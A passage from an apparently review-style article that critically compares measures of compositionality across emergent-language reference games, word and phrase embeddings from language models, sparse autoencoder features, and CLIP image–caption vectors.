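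Conklin takes this success as evidence that the languages are compositional, because a listener could not understand new messages in a language with no compositional structure. Kharitonov and Baroni reject that inference. In their experiments with hand-made languages, listeners reporting the sum and difference of the attributes got 97% of new combinations right with the entangled code, but only 6% with the regular one. When the task was to report the attributes themselves, the regular code did far better. By their standard, success with new messages shows that the language suits the task, and a low topographic similarity score could still be correct.

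## Experiments with agents that learn to communicate

When researchers construct a code themselves, they can only test whether a score detects the rule they used. Codes that agents invent allow a more practical test of whether a higher score goes with useful properties, such as being able to describe unfamiliar objects or being easy for newcomers to learn.

### Reference games

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual set-up. One network, the speaker, sees an object and sends a short string of symbols. A second network, the listener, reads the string and picks the object out of several candidates. Both receive a reward if the choice is right, and training adjusts both to earn more. The symbols mean nothing at first and acquire meanings over many rounds. In another version, the listener has no candidates and has to rebuild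 the object from the message alone, for example by naming its colour and shape.

The rebuilding and picking versions of the game reward different codes. If a speaker has 100 messages for 10,000 pictures, about 100 pictures must share each message. A listener that must rebuild the picture does best by guessing the average of the pictures that share its message, and this guess is closest when those pictures are alike. A listener that must pick the picture out of a few random candidates only needs the other candidates to have different messages. A speaker can achieve this by assigning messages to pictures at random, as long as it uses every message equally often. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that such a code can be optimal for picking but not for rebuilding, assuming that the listener can compute any function. Agents can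 therefore be very good at the picking game without giving similar pictures similar messages.

### Low error from uninformative messages

Andreas trained 100 speaker–listener pairs from different random starting points. The speaker saw two objects with two attributes each, and the listener had to rebuild both, with partial credit for a partly correct answer. Andreas withheld some pairs of objects from training to measure the generalisation gap, which is the reward on familiar inputs minus the reward on new ones.

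Languages with a lower TRE had a smaller generalisation gap (r = 0.50), as one would hope of compositional languages, but they also earned less reward (r = 0.57). Andreas attributes this largely to speakers that had learned a trivial strategy, such as sending the same message whatever they saw. Constant messages can have a TRE of 0, and they leave almost no generalisation gap because the listener does about equally badly on familiar and new objects. Such failed runs therefore strengthen both correlations.

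They don't account for everything, though. Among the runs that earned a reward above 0.5 on new objects, TRE had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap and 0.38 with the reward. So even among fairly successful agents, a lower TRE went with a smaller drop in reward on new objects and poorer communication overall.

Andreas also chose two languages to show that good generalisation does not require a low TRE. Their TREs were 4.30 and 2.96, but their rewards on new objects were almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59. Neither language was precise, since both speakers sometimes sent the same four letters for different pairs of objects. The 4.30 is puzzling, because setting every part vector to zero would give an error of only 4 for a four-letter message. Either gradient descent missed the best fit or the score covers more than the four letters in the published examples. The difference in TRE may therefore overstate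 the difference in structure between the two languages.

### Conflicting results on generalisation

Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a link between compositionality and generalisation in many versions of the rebuilding game. The objects had two to four attributes, with 4 to 100 values each. They trained agents on 90% of the combinations, kept only the runs that reached 99.9% training accuracy, and tested them on the other 10%. Agents described new combinations almost perfectly if there were enough possible objects, because the training data then combined each attribute value with many others.

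Topographic similarity and the two disentanglement scores did not predict which agents would have higher test accuracy. Within each setting, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated each score with test accuracy across runs, usually ten, that differed only in their random starting weights. At least one of the three correlations was significant at the 1% level in only 4 of 141 settings, which is about what chance would produce in 423 tests. Ten runs is a small sample, but a true correlation of 0.5 in every setting should still have given well over ten significant results for each score, provided most runs converged.

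In one typical setting, languages with a test accuracy above 98% had topographic similarities between 0.11 and 0.64. High positional disentanglement was a better sign of high test accuracy. Across all settings, 90% of the languages that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement had a test accuracy above 80%, compared with 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. However, these percentages mix large and small sets of objects, and agents generalise badly on small sets in any case.

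Kharitonov and Baroni reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*. They wrote the codes themselves and trained only the listener, so their results concern what a code makes easy to learn, not what agents invent. Which code generalised better and which was learned faster both depended on the task. One type of listener needed about 5 passes through the data to learn to report the original attributes from the regular code, and about 20 from the entangled one. It needed about 20 passes to learn to report the attributes' sum and difference from the regular code, and about 5 from the entangled one. In a third task, which mixed the attributes in another way, listeners failed on every new combination with either code.

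In another experiment, the speaker described points on a plane by their coordinates, either along the usual axes or along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each symbol in the rotated code mixes the two original coordinates, so the code is not compositional with respect to them. Listeners learned to recover the original coordinates equally well from both codes, since a network's last layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy its input.

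Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, found the opposite of Chaabouni's result. Across 30 speaker–listener pairs, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on new combinations. The main text credits this number to earlier work by Rita, but the appendix reports it as a result from these 30 pairs. The correlation was 0.74 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and only 0.29 for positional disentanglement, which was the best indicator in Chaabouni's experiments.

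A year earlier, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, had proposed an explanation for the negative results. They split the agents' training loss into two terms, one measuring whether each message picks out a single object and the other measuring how far the listener is from the best possible reading of the messages. In ordinary training, the second term kept falling on objects the agents had seen but rose on new ones. This showed that the listener was memorising, and when a listener memorises every message, the speaker is under little pressure to make its messages regular.

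Rita and colleagues reset the listener after every change to the speaker and retrained it for a fixed number of steps. They measured generalisation with a fresh listener so that the old listener's habits would not affect how well the language scored. Between about 50 and 250 steps of retraining, the agents did well on both familiar and new objects. The listener learned too little with fewer steps and memorised with more. Topographic similarity rose and fell in the same way. The best setting reached 95% accuracy on the attributes of new objects and a topographic similarity of 0.42, compared with 58% and 0.22 for ordinary training.

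The three studies of emergent languages differ in several ways:

| | Chaabouni and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Rita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2 to 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Values of each attribute | 4 to 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all objects used in training | 90% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Difference between the runs compared | Random starting weights | Random starting weights | Length of listener's training |
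| Topographic similarity and generalisation | Almost never correlated | Correlation of 0.83 | Strongly correlated |

Rita and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces too narrow a range of languages for a correlation to appear. The other two studies do not fit this explanation well. Chaabouni's typical setting produced a wide range of topographic similarities. Cheng trained speakers and listeners together in the ordinary way, and the languages' topographic similarities ranged only from 0.26 to 0.43, yet the correlation was strong.

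The amount of training data seems a better explanation. Agents that have seen 90% of the combinations from a large set make few mistakes on the rest, so a score has little to predict. Cheng's agents had seen about one object in 200 and rebuilt only 57% of new ones completely, with large differences between pairs. When data are that scarce, a regular language can help more. But nobody has isolated this factor in these studies, which also differ in other ways, such as the number of runs.

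A strong correlation also does not show that regular languages cause better generalisation. In Rita's experiment, the researchers changed how long the listener trained, and both regularity and generalisation changed. Cheng's study included a second test, in which one attribute of each object had a value that the agents had never seen. Topographic similarity predicted accuracy almost as well there (0.81), although knowing how to combine familiar parts does not give an agent a name for an unfamiliar one. Some pairs of agents may have learned the whole task better. However, accuracy on validation data predicted generalisation less well than topographic similarity did in Cheng's study, with a correlation of 0.75 for new combinations.

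### Distances between photographs

In all these games the researchers generated the objects from known attributes. Photographs don't come with a list of attributes, so the evaluator has to decide what makes two of them similar. Rita and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The listener had to find the right photograph among 1,000, and the agents received each photograph as a vector that a separate network had computed beforehand.

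They first measured the distance between two photographs as the cosine distance between these vectors. Topographic similarity was between 0.26 and 0.32, depending on the training method. They then defined distance as the share of CelebA's attribute labels on which two photographs differ, and the score for the same kind of messages dropped to between 0.13 and 0.15. The choice of distance alone roughly halved the score, which is understandable because the speaker's input was the vector and not the labels.

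Neither version of topographic similarity tracked generalisation. With about 2,100 training photographs, stopping the listener's training early raised accuracy on new photographs from 39% to 69%, but topographic similarity fell from 0.32 to 0.30 with the vectors and stayed at 0.15 with the labels. Rita and colleagues conclude that topographic similarity does not capture the structure of agents' languages for images. One possible reason, based on Ben Zion's proof, is that the agents played a picking game, which does not require similar photographs to have similar messages.

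### Passing a language on

A regular language should be easier to learn, since a learner can work out some messages without having seen them. The evidence for this is more consistent than the evidence on generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues found that new listeners learned the more compositional languages faster, even when the listeners' networks had a different architecture from the original agents'. Cheng and colleagues trained new agents to imitate each of their 30 languages. With ordinary supervised learning, imitators tended to need fewer passes through the data when the language had higher topographic similarity (a correlation of −0.65 for speakers and −0.80 for listeners).

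An imitator trained on several languages at once may also favour the more regular ones, depending on how it learns. Cheng and colleagues trained a new speaker on the messages of two to five existing speakers. With supervised learning, which rewards a compromise among all the messages, the new speaker learned a roughly even mixture of the languages. With reinforcement learning, which rewards matching any one speaker well, it favoured the language with the highest topographic similarity, though this preference weakened as the number of languages grew.

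Iterated learning uses this advantage over many generations. Researchers periodically reset the agents and train the new ones on the previous generation's messages before letting them play. Simple languages should survive this better than arbitrary ones. Elmoznino and colleagues compared iterated learning with ordinary training in a game about objects with symbolic attributes, and scored the final languages by Cᴸ, their ratio of description lengths for given sentences. Ordinary training gave a Cᴸ of 1, the lowest possible value. The agents could communicate, but their messages were arbitrary, so a newcomer who had learned some of them could not predict the others. Iterated learning gave a higher Cᴸ, and it also scored higher on topographic similarity.

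Elmoznino and colleagues see the value of 1 as an advantage over topographic similarity because it has a definite meaning. However, it applies only to that game and to the network that did the predicting. Ordinary training does not always produce an arbitrary code. In Rita's rebuilding game, a new listener got 58% of the attributes right for new objects after ordinary training, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

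The benefit of iterated learning may also be fragile. Elmoznino's agents, using a method that Yi Ren and colleagues published in 2020, showed the expected improvement, but Cheng and colleagues report that they could not replicate Ren's results. In Ren's account, learners pick up the regular features of a language first, so their topographic similarity should rise early and then settle at the teacher's level. Cheng's imitators showed no such early rise.

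### Matching symbols to named concepts

*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) proposed a measure that produces both a score and a dictionary of what the symbols mean. It counts how often each symbol occurs in messages about each named concept, such as "red" or "triangle". An algorithm then pairs symbols with concepts, using each symbol and each concept at most once, so that the pairs cover as many of these occurrences as possible. The score is the share of occurrences covered.

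In the invented code from earlier, "c" means circle after "a" but square after "b". The best dictionary pairs "a" with red, "b" with blue, "c" with circle and "d" with square. This is right for 6 of the 8 letters in the four messages, so the score is 0.75. A code that uses "a" for red in one position and circle in another also scores lower, because each symbol can have only one meaning in the dictionary. The score never falls to 0, since some symbol always accompanies some concept.

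Carmeli and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of shapes, with 17 named concepts, and on artificial objects with 50. The speaker saw several targets that shared one or more concepts, and the listener had to separate them from other objects. Two ways of training the agents on the artificial objects gave these results when the targets shared a single concept:

| Training method | Listener's accuracy | Topographic similarity | Best-match score |
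|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols as choices from a list | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Symbols as strings of binary digits | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The two scores rank the methods in opposite order. The dictionary helps explain why the first method did poorly on the best-match score. Its speaker used only 18 symbols for 50 concepts, so many concepts had no symbol of their own. But each message here was a single symbol, so the score measures whether the agents named concepts consistently, not whether they combined the names. When the messages had to convey four concepts, both methods scored only 0.23 or 0.24.

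More recently, in *CTD*, the same researchers (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) got agents to use such a dictionary almost perfectly by training them in two steps. In the first step, the speaker sees several objects that share a concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages their vectors and sends the nearest entry from a codebook, a list of learnable vectors that serve as symbols. In the second step, the speaker describes objects by sending several entries at once. The test phrases were combinations absent from the second step's training data.

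| Data | Named concepts | Accuracy, second step only | Best match, second step only | Accuracy, both steps | Best match, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of shapes | 17 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 50 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Agents that had practised only single concepts described artificial objects with five concepts perfectly, without the second step. Results were weaker on everyday photographs, for which the researchers used 80 concepts. The perfect code for artificial objects had a positional disentanglement of only 0.05 because the speaker sends its symbols as an unordered set.

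These agents had help finding the concepts. The researchers chose targets that shared a concept from their own list, and with only one target at a time, the scores for compositionality fell almost to chance. They also set the length of the message to the number of concepts in the phrase, and longer or shorter messages did worse. In the main experiments, the codebook had exactly as many entries as there were concepts. This match may not be essential, since agents given 20 entries for the ten digits used exactly ten of them. But a run with 15 entries failed, using only four. Carmeli and colleagues call learning without such supervision the essential next task.

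The QR codes contained the same information as the artificial objects, but as patterns of black and white squares. The agents identified 98% of new targets without the first step, although their symbols hardly matched the 50 concepts. Each five-concept phrase fits only one QR code, so the speaker and listener saw the same image and could have relied on any visual detail they both detected. The low score means the symbols were not a dictionary of the researchers' concepts, but they may follow some other regular scheme, perhaps one based on the patterns themselves.

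## Measurements on words, phrases and language models

People can judge whether the meaning of an English phrase follows from its words, as with "graduate student", or has to be learned separately, as with "gravy train", which means an easy source of money. Researchers can check the scores against these judgements, which they cannot do with invented codes. If a model represents meaning well, rebuilding its phrase vectors from the individual words should give a small error for "graduate student" and a large one for "gravy train".

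### Ratings of noun compounds

Andreas trained a simple embedding model on 250 million words of news text. The model learned a vector of 100 numbers for every word and every two-word phrase, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Andreas then calculated TRE, using addition to compose the vectors and cosine distance to measure the error. In an earlier study, people had rated noun compounds from 0 (least compositional) to 5 (most compositional).

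The correlation between error and rating was −0.34, so compounds that people found less compositional tended to have larger errors. The examples at both ends look sensible, with "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" having the smallest errors and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" the largest. But the overall agreement is weak. With a correlation of this size, TRE and the ratings typically agree on which of two random compounds is more compositional about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

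One reason for the disagreement may be that the vectors reflect where a phrase appears, which is not quite the same as what it means. "Polo shirt" appears among other words for clothes, so its vector may be easy to predict from "shirt" even though few people wear one to play polo. The fitting procedure can also hide an exception such as "nest egg" by moving the vectors for "nest" and "egg" towards the compound's vector, which shifts some of the error from the compound to the single words. This probably matters little here, because Andreas reports reproducing an earlier result that used given word vectors.

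### Phrases predicted from their halves

Liu and Neubig used given vectors and much longer phrases. They took two vectors for each phrase from the final layer of the small versions of four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The "average" vector is the mean over all the tokens in the phrase. The "summary" vector comes from a single position, a marker at the start of the text for the first three models and the last token for GPT-2.

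They tried six composition functions, fitting the adjustable ones on 90% of the phrases and testing on held-out phrases. The table gives the results for two of the eight combinations of model and vector. Relative error is the error divided by the error against a random phrase, so a value of 1 means the prediction is no closer to the right phrase than to a random one.

| Composition function | BERT average: cosine | BERT average: relative error | DeBERTa summary: cosine | DeBERTa summary: relative error |
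|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the halves | 0.821 | 0.39 | 0.9991 | 0.76 |
| Left half only | 0.538 | 0.81 | 0.9976 | 0.47 |
| Right half only | 0.889 | 0.22 | 0.9991 | 0.71 |
| Weighted sum | 0.887 | 0.23 | 0.9993 | 0.68 |
| Weighted sum plus a constant | 0.907 | 0.21 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| Small neural network | 0.890 | 0.23 | 0.9997 | 0.59 |

Liu and Neubig chose the weighted sum plus a constant because it had the highest cosine similarity in all seven combinations for which they list one. They write that it usually remains the best after the correction for chance, but their own numbers show it winning in only three of those seven. (For the eighth combination, GPT-2's summary vector, the listed relative errors are identical to BERT's and look like a misprint.)

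DeBERTa's summary vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so the constant alone can produce a high cosine similarity. The prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but its relative error of 0.94 means that it contains very little about the particular phrase.

In all seven combinations, copying the vector of the right half had a lower relative error than adding the vectors of the two halves. Liu and Neubig's way of splitting phrases probably explains much of this, because it tends to leave most of the words on the right. For example, it splits "in the marketplace" into "in" and "the marketplace". An average over all the words of a long phrase is then bound to resemble the average over its right half. This would also explain why longer phrases were easier to predict from the average vectors, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and cosine similarity for the three BERT-style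 models. The correction for chance does not remove this effect, since a random phrase shares few words with the correct one. A stricter control would use phrases that share words with the correct one but differ in meaning.

Names of people, places and organisations were harder to predict than other phrases in every combination except RoBERTa's summary vectors. We would expect this, because knowing the words "Alexander" and "Hamilton" does not tell anyone who Alexander Hamilton was. But the summary vectors also gave large errors for phrases like "the way", which hardly anyone would call an idiom.

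### Ratings of idioms

To compare these errors with human judgement, Liu and Neubig built a new set of phrases. In earlier sets, the phrases that people rated as more compositional were also more common, so a model could have matched the ratings just by responding to frequency. Liu and Neubig therefore paired each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies". Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional), and agreed with each other reasonably well.

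Liu and Neubig scored each phrase by the cosine similarity between its predicted and actual vectors. This score should rise with the ratings, but it barely did. The highest correlations were 0.19 and 0.14 for RoBERTa's two kinds of vector and 0.13 for BERT's average vectors. The other five were between −0.05 and 0.01, although one, for GPT-2, is marked as significant and may be a misprint for 0.09.

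They also tested whether the score was lower for an idiom than for its matched phrase, using only pairs in which the raters had found the idiom less compositional. The best result, again for RoBERTa, was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, they checked whether a phrase's vector was closer to the vector of the half that the raters said contributed more to its meaning. Six of the eight results were between 44% and 46%, and the best was 53%. RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas", for example, was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

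Length again affected the score more than meaning did. In five of the eight combinations, the score correlated with the number of words in the phrase at 0.31 to 0.45, while the human ratings barely correlated with it (0.06).

Liu and Neubig conclude that language models may not accurately distinguish compositional phrases from idioms. The results could also mean that this score is a poor way to detect the distinction. BERT's final layer is used to predict missing words, and that task doesn't require the summary vector of an isolated phrase to capture its meaning. A model might handle "gravy train" correctly inside a sentence and still produce an unremarkable vector for the phrase alone. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a low reconstruction error isn't evidence that a phrase's meaning is compositional.

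### Sentences described by concepts

Guo and colleagues described sentences by the concepts in them, not by their words. Their 2,458 sentences came from requests to a digital assistant. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark is labelled "location", "theater name" and "genre", three of the dataset's 47 concepts. For the held-out test, they used the 90 averaged vectors, one for each combination of concepts.

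Guo and colleagues tested three models: SBERT, a small model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings; a commercial embedding model from OpenAI; and Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They report the normalised cosine, which corrects for the score with shuffled labels, only for layers and training stages, but it can be calculated from their other numbers.

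| Model | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Normalised cosine | True vector among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the true vector was among the nearest five only 4% to 5% of the time. All three models therefore represent these concepts with a clear additive structure, which extends to combinations left out of the fit. But even with the correct labels, the true vector was outside the nearest five in more than 40% of cases, although averaging had removed most of the differences between individual sentences.

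The ranking of the models depends on the score. Guo and colleagues describe Llama's improvement over shuffled labels as less substantial than the other models'. This is true of the raw difference in cosine and of retrieval, but Llama comes first on the normalised cosine. Its shuffled baseline is so high that even perfect predictions could have raised the cosine by only 0.18.

Guo and colleagues also looked at five stages in the training of a BERT model, along with the same network before any training:

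| Training steps | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Normalised cosine | True vector among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 48% |

They write that compositionality increases steadily with training, citing the rising cosine and falling squared error. However, the cosine with shuffled labels also rises. The normalised cosine jumps during the first 20,000 steps and then stays roughly level, and retrieval fluctuates without a trend. With only 90 vectors, a difference of a few percentage points in retrieval could easily be chance.

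The first row is the most surprising because retrieval is already at 44% before any training, the same as after a million steps, even though the normalised cosine is almost 0. An untrained network starts with a random vector for each word and mixes these vectors in random ways. Requests about films tend to share words such as "movie", so their vectors also have something in common. This shared part is tiny compared with what all the vectors have in common, so it hardly affects the cosine, but it is enough to find the nearest neighbours. Successful retrieval therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the concepts, since it may only reflect that sentences about the same things use the same words.

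*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* used vectors from a newer Mistral model to compare real compound words with invented ones like "zoodough", which are unlikely to appear in any training text. The vectors for the component words predicted the vectors for both kinds of compound about equally well. The paper concludes that compositionality arises from the architecture of the models and not from their training. The untrained BERT gives this idea some support, since the architecture alone produced much of the retrieval accuracy. But the invented words do not test it, because a trained model may have learned from thousands of real compounds how to treat a new one. To separate the effects of architecture and training, we would have to compare trained and untrained versions of the same network on the same words.

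In SBERT, the normalised cosine rises from 0.49 at the input to 0.66 at the fifth of six layers, then drops to 0.56 at the last. Retrieval peaks at 66% in the fourth layer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the scores fall at the end because the final layer specialises in the model's task. The raw cosine drops more, from 0.94 to 0.78, but mostly because the final layer spreads all the vectors further apart. At the input, the sentence's vector is little more than the average of its word vectors, so some additive structure is there before the network has done any computation.

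The vectors for film viewers in the same study scored higher, with a cosine of 0.97, and the right vector was the nearest one 94% of the time. However, these results cover only 14 groups, with an average of more than 400 people each.

### Two descriptions of the same word vectors

Guo and colleagues also described one set of vectors in two ways. The vectors came from word2vec, a 2013 model that gives each word a single vector of 300 numbers. The grammatical description used MorphoLex, a database that splits words into roots and suffixes, so that "weightily" becomes "weight", "y" and "ly". The description based on meaning used WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "a cat is a kind of feline".

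WordNet does not list parts of words' meanings, so Guo and colleagues trained a second set of vectors, with 20 numbers each, to predict the links in WordNet. They then measured how strongly the word2vec vectors correlated with the WordNet vectors and with a table of 81 suffixes. Both correlations were well above those for shuffled words.

The two descriptions can both be right, because neither result shows that a description accounts for the whole vector. A word2vec vector can record both that "weightily" has to do with weight and that it is an adverb. Similarly, in the table of four objects, colour alone explains half of the variance and shape alone explains the other half. By contrast, when we relabelled the objects, "colour and match" was a competing description to "colour and shape".

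Two descriptions can also both beat chance because they overlap. If every red object were a circle and every blue object a square, colour and shape would explain the same variance. The two descriptions of words probably overlap too, since suffixes carry meaning. Nouns in "-ness" usually name qualities, and WordNet links many words that share a root. Measuring how much each description contributes would require fitting both together and seeing how much the error grows when either is removed. Guo and colleagues did not do this, so their result shows that word2vec vectors contain information related to both descriptions, but not which of them, if either, gives the parts the vectors are built from.

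Guo and colleagues tried to rebuild the vectors of 278 words, each with several suffixes, from roots and suffixes alone. The predictions for held-out words had a cosine of 0.44, higher than with any of the shuffled tables, and an average squared error of 39.9, against at least 43.9 with the shuffled tables. They call these values low and note that the description leaves out much of the information in the vectors.

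Part of the error may come from the test rather than the vectors. If a root occurs in only one word, holding out that word leaves no data for fitting the root's vector, so the prediction has to rely on the suffixes. It is also unclear how many roots the fit included. According to the paper, the table has 45 columns for all roots and suffixes together, but the paper's word list contains more than 45 different roots.

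### Comparing natural languages

Linguists have long debated whether all languages are equally compositional. Some argue that irregularity in one respect is offset by regularity in another. Others argue that languages with many adult learners, such as English, come under pressure to be easier to learn and so become more compositional.

Elmoznino and colleagues used Cᴸ, their description-length score for given sentences, to compare French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They got the sentences by running about 414,000 English photo captions through a translation model. They represented each sentence's meaning by its vector from a multilingual embedding model, then measured how quickly a network learned to predict the vectors from the sentences. They left out English because they thought the embedding model had probably seen far more of it than of any other language.

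The four scores were almost equal, with Japanese slightly higher than the rest. Elmoznino and colleagues take this as support for the view that languages are equally compositional. Topographic similarity, by contrast, was close to 0 for the three European languages and −0.2 for Japanese. Taken literally, the negative value means that Japanese sentences with more different wording tend to have more similar meanings, which is hard to believe.

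The low values are less strange given that most pairs of captions for different photographs differ in nearly every word. A distance based on wording may then depend more on the captions' lengths than on their meaning. Synonyms and flexible word order weaken the correlation further. Near-zero topographic similarity is therefore poor evidence that French or German lacks compositional structure.

The near-equality of Cᴸ rests on several assumptions, however:

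- **Equal expressiveness.** The comparison relies on K(Z) being the same for every language.
- **Faithful translation.** The sentences are machine translations of simple English captions. They may follow English more closely than sentences that native speakers would write, and their quality may vary between languages.
- **Vectors as meanings.** The embedding model may also be better in some languages than in others, and Elmoznino and colleagues doubt that its vectors capture everything a sentence means to a person.
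- **Known words.** The network that learned to predict the vectors started with the embedding model's own word vectors. The score therefore measures how hard it is to learn to combine words, not how hard it is to learn the words.

The choice of embedding model also makes similar scores likely. Developers typically train multilingual models to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector, so the meanings to be predicted were almost the same in all four languages. The network that predicted them had the same architecture as the embedding model. The experiment shows that such a network learns to map each language to these vectors at about the same rate. Testing whether the languages are equally compositional for human speakers would need a measure of meaning that doesn't come from a model built to treat languages alike.

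### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

All of these tests use parts that people named, whether words, suffixes or concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of features from a language model's internal vectors. One half of the autoencoder gives each feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them, and the other half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original vector with few active features. For a vector h, the result is

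h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction.

This equation makes the representation additive by design. It does not follow that the features' effects on the model's behaviour are additive, because the later layers can combine them in complicated ways. Ma and colleagues measured how far the effects depart from a sum. They used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, which are small models with published weights. (Companies keep the internal vectors of their leading models private, so outsiders cannot run this test on them.)

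For each prompt, they took the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the 16 most active features. The test then had four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the 16 contributions and remove the others from the vector, leaving everything else in it unchanged, including the autoencoder's error.
2. Run the rest of the model and record a number that describes its behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, this is how strongly the model prefers the correct form of the verb.
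3. Repeat this for 384 subsets, and use 256 of them to fit a constant plus one effect for each feature.
4. Predict the behaviour for the other 128 subsets. The additivity residual is the mean squared error of these predictions divided by the variance of the behaviour.

A residual of 0 means that the individual effects predict every combination perfectly. If the rest of the model were linear, the residual would be 0 for any set of directions, so a low value alone is weak evidence about the autoencoder.

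That is why Ma and colleagues repeated the test with rotated contributions, which are mixtures of the original ones. With only three contributions a, b and c, for example, one possible rotation replaces them with

(2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3 and (2a + 2b − c)/3

The new contributions span the same space and still sum to a + b + c. The comparison is fair because removing random subsets of either set gives vectors with the same average and overall spread, but the vectors vary along different directions.

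The learned features' advantage, which appeared in all 18 combinations of model and task, varied a great deal. The table gives the median residuals for five of them:

| Model and task | Learned features | Rotated contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Mistral, choice of pronoun | 0.0243 | 0.1411 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma, finding the indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
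| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

In the last row, the learned features beat the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts, which is nearly a tie. The largest residual for rotated contributions in any of the 18 combinations was 0.18, so even arbitrary directions predicted at least 82% of the variation. Much of the additivity therefore comes from the model and the layer, and the rest from the choice of features.

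The layer matters because the main tests used fairly late layers, when the model has little computation left to do. In Mistral, the residual for a simple copying task fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. The residual for the rotated contributions usually fell too, but the learned features had the lower residual at every layer that Ma and colleagues compared.

When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. We would expect this of any smooth function, which is closer to linear over smaller changes.

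Additivity can fail badly for larger interventions. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added as many as 16 feature directions across different layers of Llama to influence its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. A sum of the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of features reduced this to 39%. Someone who chose directions by their separate effects could therefore be quite wrong about their combined effect.

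These residuals are separate from reconstruction error, which measures how well the features rebuild the model's vectors. Ma and colleagues compared the two properties in six autoencoders on the same layer of a smaller Gemma model. Prompts with a higher additivity residual tended to have more errors in the predicted direction of a combined effect, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Reconstruction error correlated only weakly with the same errors (−0.11 to −0.01). An autoencoder that rebuilds the vectors more accurately therefore does not necessarily have features whose effects are easier to add up.

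## Measurements on images and captions

CLIP has one network for pictures and another for captions. They were trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. To label a new picture, we compare its vector with those of several candidate captions and choose the caption with the highest cosine similarity. We can therefore judge a rebuilt caption vector both by its distance from the original and by whether it still matches the right pictures.

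### Real words and ideal words

Trager and colleagues tried this on two collections of photographs in which each label names an attribute and an object. MIT-States shows everyday things in various states, and UT Zappos shows shoes. They classified the photographs with three sets of vectors:

- Full captions: CLIP produces a separate vector for every combination, from a caption such as "an image of a broken bottle".
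- Real words: CLIP produces one vector for "image of a broken object" and another for "image of a bottle", and a photograph's similarities to the two are added up.
- Ideal words: the vector for "broken" is the average of the full-caption vectors for all broken things, and the vector for "bottle" is the average for all bottles.

The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each set found the right combination, attribute and object.

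| | MIT-States: combination | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: combination | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| Real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

The real words and the ideal words have the same names, so the difference between the last two rows is due entirely to the source of the vectors. It is largest for shoe attributes, where ideal words nearly double the accuracy.

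On MIT-States, ideal words also beat the full captions, even though they are only averages of the full-caption vectors and so contain no extra information. The 115 attributes and 245 objects make 28,175 captions, many of them absurd. Averaging may help by smoothing out CLIP's erratic vectors for the absurd captions. Ideal words need only 360 vectors. These results don't measure how accurately ideal words rebuild the captions' vectors.

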